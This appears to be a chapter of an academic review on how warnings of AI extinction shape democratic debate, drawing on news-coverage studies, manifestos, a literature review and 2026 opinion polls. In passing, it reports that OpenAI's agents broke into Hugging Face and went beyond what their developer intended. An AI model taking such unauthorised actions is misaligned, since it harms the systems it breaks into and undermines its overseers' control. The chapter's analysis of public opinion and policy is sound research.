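Future people may bear the consequences of today's decisions about AI but cannot vote on them, so a debate among living adults is incomplete by Habermas's standard. Somebody has to speak for future people, and those who warn of extinction claim to do so, but the unborn cannot dismiss a representative who gets their interests wrong. Hobson and Corry have the same worry about those who claim to speak for humanity. Extinction adds another problem, because the people it would "deprive" would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether one can wrong somebody in that way. That problem does not arise for children, who already exist, cannot vote and have the longest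 stake in the outcome of anyone alive. As a modest compromise, Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can advise and criticise public bodies but cannot overrule them.

Warnings can also bring people into politics. In June 1982 a crowd that the press put at up to a million gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and voters in several American states approved freeze resolutions that November. The nuclear danger that had led to secrecy and presidential power in an earlier decade now produced a mass movement. Cremer and Kemp themselves report that citizens who deliberate about a danger often become more concerned and readier to act, and they cite climate assemblies that recommended sweeping changes. If informed citizens often become more worried, their worry is not in itself a sign that someone has manipulated them.

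A movement that only asks people to endorse a demand gives them less say than one that lets them change it, and even a large movement can leave out the people its proposals would hurt.

### What each argument predicts under the five tests

Each argument implies a prediction about what happens where catastrophic framing gains influence, and a researcher could look for evidence of it in news coverage, hearings, laws or citizens' discussions. The predictions describe tendencies, so one contrary case would not refute any of them.

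| Argument | Breadth of agenda | Inclusion | Reason-giving | Range of remedies | Revisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securitization | Survival, usually the nation's, outranks other goals | Security officials and cleared experts displace the public | Speakers appeal to urgency and secret evidence | Emergency powers and competition with rivals crowd out restraint | Measures outlast the danger that justified them |
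| Expected value, with future people counted | Present harms fall in priority, whatever their size | Forecasters gain influence over those affected | Speakers cite probabilities that outsiders cannot check | Intrusive policies become acceptable for a tiny cut in risk | New evidence rarely changes the ranking |
| Nordmann's "if" and "then" | How to control a future system replaces whether to build it | Specialists in hypothetical systems lead the debate | Speakers drop their conditions | Alignment research displaces delay and bans | Doubts about feasibility don't reopen the question |
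| Distraction claim | Present harms get less coverage, money or committee time than they otherwise would | People whom AI has already harmed testify less | No clear prediction | Fewer proposals on discrimination, fraud and work | No clear prediction |
| Democratic defence | Present harms keep their place or gain | New groups join the debate | More people ask for evidence and get it | Options that insiders had ruled out return | Early action keeps later choices open |

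Critics and defenders of catastrophic framing disagree most clearly about whether it draws attention away from present harms. Counting articles or bills will not settle this, because present harms may get a smaller share of attention even as the total attention they get grows. Showing that a warning caused the change also requires an estimate of what people would have attended to without it. The range of remedies under discussion offers a different kind of evidence. Securitization theory and Nordmann's objection both imply that bans and joint restraint will drop out of serious discussion. A legislature that publicly weighed a moratorium alongside audits and liability, and explained its choice, would be evidence against both.

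## Studies of news coverage, policy documents and academic papers

Counts of articles are a limited but direct record of which dangers reach the public. To produce them, researchers sort each text or passage into categories with written definitions, which is called coding, and then count the results. Two people usually code the same sample to check how often they agree. In large collections, a language model does most of the sorting, and the researchers compare its labels with the human ones. The model's precision is the proportion of its labels that are correct, and its recall is the proportion of relevant passages it found.

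### Existential risk's share of the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the risks that English-language news outlets in 27 countries reported. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, using 41 terms and found about 1.2 million articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only national outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. They could not download most of the remaining articles, often because of paywalls, which left 42,853. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify negative impacts of AI in 16,312 of these articles and summarise each impact in a sentence.

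Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o then applied their definitions to the rest. An article can appear in more than one row of the results.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles that report a negative impact | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, political deception, weaker journalism |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination, breach of copyright |
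| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech, help with making weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Use of energy and water |

Existential risk came up in about one in fourteen of the articles that reported some harm. These roughly 1,180 articles were under 3% of everything the researchers downloaded. Both shares are probably too high, because GPT-4o applied the label too often. In the hand-coded sample, it labelled about 48 summaries as mentioning existential risk, while human coders labelled 38 (precision 0.75, recall 0.95). If it made the same errors throughout, the true share of harm-reporting articles would be nearer 6%.

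Allaham and colleagues conclude that the news media are more concerned with tangible, present risks than with the dangers of superintelligence that public figures emphasise. Their figures support this, and are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction has taken over the news. But the table includes only the six kinds of risk for which GPT-4o had a recall of at least 0.7, and these are not the six most common. System and operational failures made up 129 of the 1,060 hand-coded summaries, more than three times as many as existential risk, but they are missing from the ranking because the model found only about half of them. Concerns about concentrated power are also missing, because the model found only about a quarter of those.

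The existential category includes wars and cyber conflicts that follow a loss of control, even though humanity might well survive them, while chemical and biological weapons fall under content safety. These figures therefore can't show how much coverage catastrophic risk received as a whole.

They also do not show change over time, because they average nearly three years of coverage, beginning almost eleven months before ChatGPT's release. Existential risk may have had a much larger share in the spring of 2023, when the two best-known open letters appeared, than before or after. American outlets supplied 43% of the downloaded articles, Icelandic outlets supplied six articles, and Latin American outlets supplied none.

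### Differences by country and party

In that sample, existential risk had its largest share in Europe and the Middle East (9.0% each), compared with 6.7% in North America. Africa had the smallest share. These gaps are modest, and societal risks had the largest share in every region.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares coverage in six countries using a different set of categories, the seven broad domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. Of the 31,252 articles downloaded, 12,385 reported negative impacts. GPT-4o again did the sorting, and this time it matched the researchers' coding of 300 summaries much more closely. The table gives the results for four of the seven domains.

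| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

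South African and American outlets wrote most about economic and environmental harm, while outlets in the other four countries wrote most about malicious use. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why discrimination featured so often in South African and Israeli coverage. They did not test this and say they lack the local expertise to do so.

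The six-country study does not report what share of coverage concerned existential risk. The MIT scheme groups extinction with chatbot mistakes in the domain "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". This domain appeared in 21.4% of the Israeli articles and 20.0% of the American ones, but neither figure measures how much coverage was about extinction.

The researchers also compared 69 American outlets by political leaning. Outlets on the right reported malicious use in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for outlets on the left. Outlets on the left covered socioeconomic and environmental harm more often (36.7% to 25.7%). Surprisingly, outlets on the right covered discrimination and toxic content more often (36.1% to 24.9%).

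Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founders as people of colour and that chatbots favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on the arrest of a heavily pregnant woman whom a facial recognition system had wrongly matched to a carjacking suspect. Both sides were writing about discrimination but disagreed about who its victims were, so a count that puts these stories in one category makes right-leaning and left-leaning American outlets look more alike than they are.

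Right-leaning outlets seem slightly more likely than left-leaning ones to mention existential risk. In the safety domain, right-leaning outlets wrote about the loss of control over civilisation and left-leaning ones about guardrails that are easy to break, but that contrast rests on a few quotations. The 27-country study counted articles and found existential risk in 9.1% of those from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. In Oceania, the figure for right-leaning outlets was 23.1%, but very few of the region's articles came from such outlets. The overall difference of about two percentage points is too small to make human extinction a partisan subject, at least up to October 2024.

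The two studies share researchers, a database, a period and much of their method, so they are not independent checks on each other. The evidence on partisan differences is also weaker than the significance tests suggest. Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles in the six-country study. The tests treat every article as a separate observation, although one newsroom can publish hundreds with the same editorial line. A single prolific website could therefore account for much of the apparent difference between left and right.

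### Manifestos and the remedies they exclude

The news studies record which problems outlets mention but not what anyone proposes to do about them. A close reading of a few texts can be more useful for studying remedies than a large count. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos, each from a different camp, as examples of sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared pictures of a desirable or feared future that people expect technology to bring about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, represents those who warn of extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, represents critical scholars, who study the harm AI does now.

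| Dimension | MIRI, *The Problem* | Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligence wipes out humanity unless governments intervene | Growth and technology bring abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities, who may also refuse it |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and everyone loses if AI is misaligned | Markets reward builders, and regulators hold them back | Solidarity, shared authorship and fair pay for those who take part in research |
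| Role of science and technology | AI takes over research and outruns human understanding | Technology can solve every material problem | Technology is political, and its effects depend on who controls it |
| Human agency | A brief chance for coordinated international action | Entrepreneurs, if governments leave them alone | Communities that organise and resist |

Each picture makes some policies look pointless. If humanity will die unless governments stop superintelligence, the measure that matters is a worldwide "off switch", and an audit or a liability rule can at best delay extinction. If all good things come from growth, any regulation leads to deaths and reduces prosperity, so the main question left by Andreessen's text is how much regulation to remove. If AI reproduces the inequalities of the society that builds it, technical fixes to a biased system do not address the cause, and the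 remedies are to shift power towards those affected and sometimes not to build the system. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the camp's solution.

"Deterministic" is too strong a word for this. Nearly every warning, including a doctor's advice to a smoker, takes the form "this will happen unless we act" and is meant to persuade people that they can change the outcome. The narrower finding, that each manifesto treats a single kind of intervention as adequate, is more useful. It still needs some care in DAIR's case, because DAIR's document explains how a research institute means to work, and its lack of a legislative programme is weak evidence of which laws its members would support. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves describe critical scholarship as favourable to regulation and credit it with informing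 the European Union's AI Act.

MIRI's manifesto mainly proposes international restraint, and the measures at risk of dropping out of its discussion are milder ones. This does not fit the prediction, which follows from both securitization theory and Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics, that talk of catastrophe pushes bans and joint restraint out of the discussion. However, one manifesto cannot show what happens in a legislature, where people who want a ban have to bargain with those who don't.

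Oldenburg and Papyshev also find deterministic assumptions in the AI policies of the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China. They chose these examples to illustrate their argument, and they admit that they do not know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel. Two earlier studies they cite offer firmer evidence about policy documents. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach read the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four present AI as inevitable and disruptive, though their plans for responding to it differ. Onur Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft AI Act and found that companies, campaigners and other groups presented the problem in distinct and often conflicting ways.

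Oldenburg and Papyshev propose "pragmatic governance", in which officials would record the effects of AI systems, try policies out on a small scale and revise them in public. This would do well on the test of revisability, but nobody can learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. They raise this objection themselves and reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and repairable, but leave open whether that will last.

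### The language of threat and the language of risk

People who fear the same catastrophe may describe it differently. A study of 25 speech acts, or public statements intended to change how people treat an issue, separates a language of threat from a language of risk. This is close to Hobson and Corry's distinction between a looming cause of harm and a condition that makes harm possible. MIRI's warning that superintelligence "will be able to destroy us" uses the language of threat, since it presents superintelligence as a kind of enemy that someone must stop. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is closer to the language of risk. It groups extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as something to mitigate, and governments treat pandemic mitigation as ongoing work that they don't expect to finish.

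The same document often combines the language of risk management with the language of emergency. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 referred to a "risk" of losing control of civilisation, which suggests management, and called for an immediate six-month pause, which suggests an emergency. Twenty-five statements are enough to show how the two kinds of language work, but too few to establish which dominates public debate.

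### What 81 academic papers leave out

Journalists and campaigners can cite academic research on existential risk, so its quality affects whether they can give good reasons for their warnings. To review this research, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed publications, on 27 September 2024 for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 records and kept 81 after removing duplicates, screening abstracts and excluding papers that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each remaining paper, using a common coding sheet.

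The first finding concerns anthropomorphism, describing machines as though they were people. Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans, through the Turing test, victories at chess and Go, or benchmark scores, and so present the two as rivals. A considerable proportion also link the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or awareness, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire them. One paper predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality.

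The second finding is that the papers very often include calculations of when a catastrophe will occur and how likely it is, and that these vary enormously. One author sets 5% as the minimum acceptable level of AI risk. Two others suggest that a particular kind of AI system could reduce the danger from misaligned general intelligence to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures give their authors the standing of experts who can calculate the future, and that anyone who claims to know how to reduce a risk by a certain amount is implicitly demanding action on that claim.

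The third finding is that almost none of the papers discuss what advanced AI would require outside the model, such as chips, electricity, investment, regulation and political conditions, or who would own it. The papers generally present AI as an agent that improves by itself. Among the few exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that limits on hardware and research productivity make runaway growth in intelligence unlikely, and another author, Leggett, compares uncontrolled AI to a corporate economy that already manipulates people for profit.

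This weakness affects remedies, because a paper that never mentions data centres or the companies that own them is unlikely to propose regulating either. The review has weaknesses too. It reports its findings as "many", "a considerable proportion" and "almost no", without counts, so readers cannot tell whether thirty papers or sixty invoke consciousness. Its criticism of appeals to consciousness also does not apply to the best-known argument for existential risk, since Bostrom's two theses require only that a system be capable and pursue a goal, whether or not it feels anything. And a gap in the literature is not evidence against its conclusion. Papers that ignore the supply of chips are carelessly argued, but they may still be right about what AI will do if the chips arrive.

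Bareis and colleagues, who do not claim to be neutral, want to move attention from the worst possible outcomes to the harm AI does now, and they think speculation about extinction is detrimental to regulation. They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", a phrase for problems it would be nice to have, than to anything policymakers should prioritise. Their review will persuade readers who share their starting point, but they assume that attention is limited and do not test whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm. Their account of the politics is also imprecise in places. They say Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policy, whereas Oldenburg and Papyshev present Andreessen as a declared opponent of that agenda.

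Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of databases also affects the result. Critics and many people who work on AI safety seem to publish outside them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used different search terms and found a literature mostly about practical engineering, so each review's picture of the field depends on the terms it searched for.

The search is also old for such a fast-moving subject, as it took place almost two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. Bareis and colleagues treat AI beyond human control as a future that nobody can prove or disprove, only judge as more or less plausible. Extinction remains as speculative as it was before the incident, but papers written since then can draw on records of agents that went beyond what their developer had intended. A new review might find more in those papers about companies, safeguards and infrastructure.

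### Whether present harms lost ground after 2023

The distraction claim is about change, so testing it requires figures from before and after the warnings of spring 2023. Data on searches, social media, grants and policy allow a rough test.

Google searches show little sign of a loss of interest. Searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and copyright were higher after the warnings received wide coverage than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. Interest in most of the leading critics and their organisations held steady or rose. On Twitter, now X, critics such as the linguist Emily Bender and Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, gained followers faster during and after the wave of warnings than before it.

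A regression on searches since January 2022 was meant to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of general excitement about AI. For ten of the 14 topics, people and organisations it covered, all concerned with present harms, the estimated effect could not be distinguished from zero. An increase of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a smaller fall for "AI ethics". It was also associated with a rise of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and 0.4 for Bender. One plausible explanation for the rises is that journalists reporting a warning asked critics to respond. But the estimates are valid only if nothing else drove both kinds of search, and a lawsuit or a product launch in the same week could easily have done so.

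Grants increased. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its grants to DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, and in October 2025 a group of ten, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. Foundations often take months to decide on grants, so the awards of summer 2023 may reflect priorities from before the warnings, and the later announcements are better evidence that funders did not abandon the field.

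The evidence from policy is more mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. Stanford University's AI Index counted 49 state laws on AI in 2023 and 131 in 2024. But at the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That is a reasonable division of labour, but a summit has a fixed number of sessions, so the focus on existential risk left fewer for other harms.

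These series show that interest in present harms did not collapse. They cannot rule out that it grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, because ChatGPT raised interest in all AI topics at the same time. The search and follower data also stop in 2023, long before the incidents and election campaigns of 2026. A better test would use the articles that Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected, which cover the whole of 2023. Sorting them by week would show whether stories about discrimination or lost jobs became rarer just after each major warning, compared with the trend before it. Neither of their studies reports such a comparison.

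### Why counting frames does not show their effect

The two news studies count topics rather than full frames, because a label such as "existential risk" records only the first of Entman's four elements, the problem. GPT-4o's summaries also remove the context in which a claim appeared. The model was instructed to list every negative impact that an article described, so a column that mentioned extinction only to ridicule it could count the same as one that took it seriously, and a passing remark in the last paragraph counts as much as a front-page investigation.

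The figures also don't account for who reads the articles. An article that ten people read counts as much as one that reached ten million, and articles behind paywalls are left out, though some of the most influential readers see them. Readers also choose their outlets, and editors know what their readers like, so a count of articles can't be used to tell whether coverage shaped readers' views or followed them. If the audience of a right-leaning website worries more about extinction than other people do, the coverage may have caused the worry, or the editors may have noticed it and supplied what their readers wanted.

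To find an effect, researchers need to observe people as well as texts. In the Klan rally experiment, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley could attribute the difference in tolerance to the television reports because they chose which report each student saw. McCombs and Shaw found only a correlation, but they still had to survey voters to find it.

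## Opinion polls on AI and human survival

A single poll can show what people think, but not where their views came from. Several polling organisations questioned Americans about AI in September 2026, during a public argument about its dangers. Current and former employees of Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, and President Trump had called such warnings a hoax.

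### The polls of September 2026

Public First, a London research firm, carried out the first of these polls for the news organisation Politico. (It is not the American group of the same name, which funds candidates who favour AI regulation.) The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the sample and the main results. CBS News and YouGov began polling the day after Public First finished, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes their findings. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September.

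| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% "moderate" |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most worry that they will |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, online and by telephone | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
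| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |

AP-NORC also asked what the government should treat as important in its approach to AI, which relates more closely to extinction than the question on pace. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

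### How 63% became the headline

Common Dreams quoted Politico's summary that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day." That figure is the sum of the top three answers, and grouping the answers differently would have supported quite different headlines.

| Answers counted | Share | A headline that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 17% | One in six Americans expect AI to destroy humanity |
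| "Almost certain" or "significant" | 37% | More than a third see a significant risk or worse |
| "Almost certain", "significant" or "moderate" | 63% | Most Americans see at least a moderate risk |
| Everything below "significant", including "don't know" | 63% | Most Americans do not call the risk significant |

The last two rows both come to 63% because the 26% who answered "moderate" can be added to either side. Politico's choice is defensible, since a moderate chance of human extinction would be appalling by the standards engineers apply to bridges or aircraft. But the pollsters didn't ask respondents for a number, and some may have picked the middle answer because they had no firm view. Other outlets went further than Politico. Landymore (2026) reported the same poll under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although respondents had rated the size of a risk,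 not their own fear.

Quinnipiac's 73% combines respondents who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned. It is ten points higher than Politico's figure, but the two don't conflict. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, because so much is at stake, and still tell Public First that the risk was low. The words "could potentially" also make Quinnipiac's question easy to agree with, since respondents only have to think a threat is possible.

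The polls agree more closely if one counts only the strongest answers. Quinnipiac found 38% "very concerned", and 37% told Public First that the risk was significant or almost certain. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The scales differ, so some of this agreement is luck. Still, about a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and another quarter to a third give a middling answer that headline writers can either include in the share who are alarmed or leave out.

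### Extinction beside other dangers

In the same Ipsos survey, fewer people saw a high risk of human extinction than of any other danger that The Pulse of NH lists. Some 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% that it would increase inequality. When Quinnipiac asked which of two sources of harm to humanity worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A March 2026 YouGov survey found a similar pattern for technology in general, with 84% concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about its effect on privacy, and only 41% about a technology ending the human race.

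The polling counts against the strongest form of the distraction claim, at least for public opinion. After weeks of warnings about extinction, Americans were still more likely to see a high risk from hacking or lost jobs than from extinction. The polling doesn't show whether the claim holds for newspapers or committees, which have limited space and time, whereas a survey respondent can worry about everything on a list. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job, and in the same interview he brought up the killer robots of *Terminator*.

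### Slower, but not stopped

Most people want companies to develop AI more slowly, and few want them to stop for good. Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives offered. A Public First poll for Politico asked people whether AI is already "good enough" and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, or whether they should continue because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The pause was chosen by 48% and continuing by 31%, and most of the rest didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options, including a slowdown, which 47% chose. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some of the 48% who chose a pause in the Politico poll would presumably have preferred a slowdown if it had been an option. CBS News and YouGov also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

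Public First put the same choice to over two thousand people each in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while between 31% and 40% preferred to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). In every country a majority saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. An average of 12% thought destruction almost certain, lower than the American figure of 17%.

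Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that majorities in several of the six countries thought it acceptable for their own country to fall behind in AI if that meant developing it more safely. Sears argued that great powers tend to put national security ahead of the security of humanity, but these answers suggest that many of their citizens would not. However, almost half of Trump's voters said that the United States must not fall behind other countries, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. The question also did not mention a rival, but when a Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025 mentioned countries like China, eight in ten still preferred careful development to a rapid advance.

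Independent standards are the most popular remedy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails. Before the summer's events, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Such agreement is harder to reach in a legislature, because survey respondents can favour "independent standards" without deciding who would write them, how much delay would be tolerable or what would happen to a company that failed to meet them.

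### Whom people trust

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Yet in the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make the companies' products seem more powerful or important. Only a minority of the public therefore shares the suspicion Heidy Khlaaf voiced after the Hugging Face break-in, that talk of rogue machines suits AI companies.

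These answers are compatible. A person may think an executive sincerely fears a catastrophe and still not trust him to prevent one, particularly if he is building the technology he fears. An executive can also both believe a warning and profit from it, so a choice between sincerity and marketing is incomplete. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), large majorities thought AI companies encouraged people to use AI to gain power for the companies and to replace workers.

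The public rates politicians little better on AI. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling it. When Labow and her colleagues asked which party would handle the issue better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. In the Fox News poll, 28% of registered voters said the technology industry should regulate AI, 26% said state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

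Few people trust the industry's leaders, so it is odd that the industry came first. Voters may think that only the companies understand their own systems, or they may distrust everyone else as much. Gutmann and Thompson ask that citizens have grounds for trusting experts. Independent standards could provide those grounds, but the public has not agreed on who should set them.

### Where party matters

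The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that in Politico's results, 17% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 17% of those who voted for Kamala Harris thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which is about the risks of AI in general, shows a much wider gap.

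| View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | Blaze Media |
| The risk that it will is at least moderate | 70% | 60% | The Express Tribune |
| Companies should pause development | 58% | 44% | The Express Tribune |
| The risk of human extinction is high | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
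| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |

Republicans and Democrats gave similar weight to human control, workers' jobs and innovation when AP-NORC asked about the government's priorities. The environment mattered more to Democrats, while economic growth and competition with countries like China mattered more to Republicans.

This division is recent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters, according to BusinessWorld. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

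Trump's stance may explain part of this. People often take their cue from politicians they support, so his dismissal of the warnings could have held back a rise among conservatives. It could also have encouraged liberals to take the opposite side. The polls are consistent with both explanations, but also with a third, that liberals came to distrust the technology companies for reasons unrelated to extinction.

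### Change since 2023

Our World in Data points out that comparable figures over several years are rare because most surveys on AI are run only once. Two American series are long enough to be useful. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The wording changed slightly in 2022 and has stayed the same since. YouGov has asked how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

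| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% (April) |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% (November–December) |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% (June) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives (September) |

General unease about AI jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has hardly changed since. ChatGPT spread rapidly in those months and the first wave of warnings about extinction appeared, so it is unclear from Pew's figures which mattered more. Fear of extinction has varied more. It fell ten points after the spring of 2023, to 36% in late 2024 (MarketingProfs), and then began to rise again (YouGov, 2025). The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good also dipped, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, before rising to 39%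 in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Concern about extinction may therefore follow the news, and it could fade again if warnings become less frequent.

The events of summer 2026 seem to have had little effect on more general opinions about AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% already held this view in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. AP-NORC found nearly the same share, 64%, in late September, although Pew also offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. Quinnipiac likewise found little change since March in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives.

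YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing unease. The share of Britons who say laws and regulation would make people more comfortable with AI has also risen, from 62% in the winter of 2022–23 to 72% two years later, according to surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. But people may want regulation because of fraud or faulty decisions, so this rise doesn't show that more people fear extinction.

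### How firm the opinions are

Many respondents know little about AI. In March 2026, 34% of American adults said they knew just some about it, and 19% said they knew hardly anything (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). People who have never thought about human extinction will still usually answer a pollster's question about it, and may answer differently the following week.

In April 2023, YouGov tested how much its own questions had affected its results. Its first survey, of 20,810 adults, had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about the end of the human race, and critics said this had primed people to worry. The second survey, of 1,000 citizens, left out the earlier mention, also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. In both surveys, 46% were concerned, so the original result was not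 just a product of the questions that came before it.

In the second survey, only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race when YouGov named no cause, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent as judgements of probability, because extinction by nuclear weapons can't be more likely than extinction by any cause. Naming a vivid cause makes people more worried, and any poll that asks only about AI will have this effect. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

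YouGov randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question cited the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it cited their critics too. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. With only about 330 people per version, though, the test could easily have missed an effect of five points. The same version that got 61% had also got 69% in the first survey a few days earlier. The later sample was slightly different and the questions came in another order, but a shift that large in identical wording suggests that many people had not made up their minds. (Experiments that vary the message rather than the question come closer to measuring the effect of a frame.)

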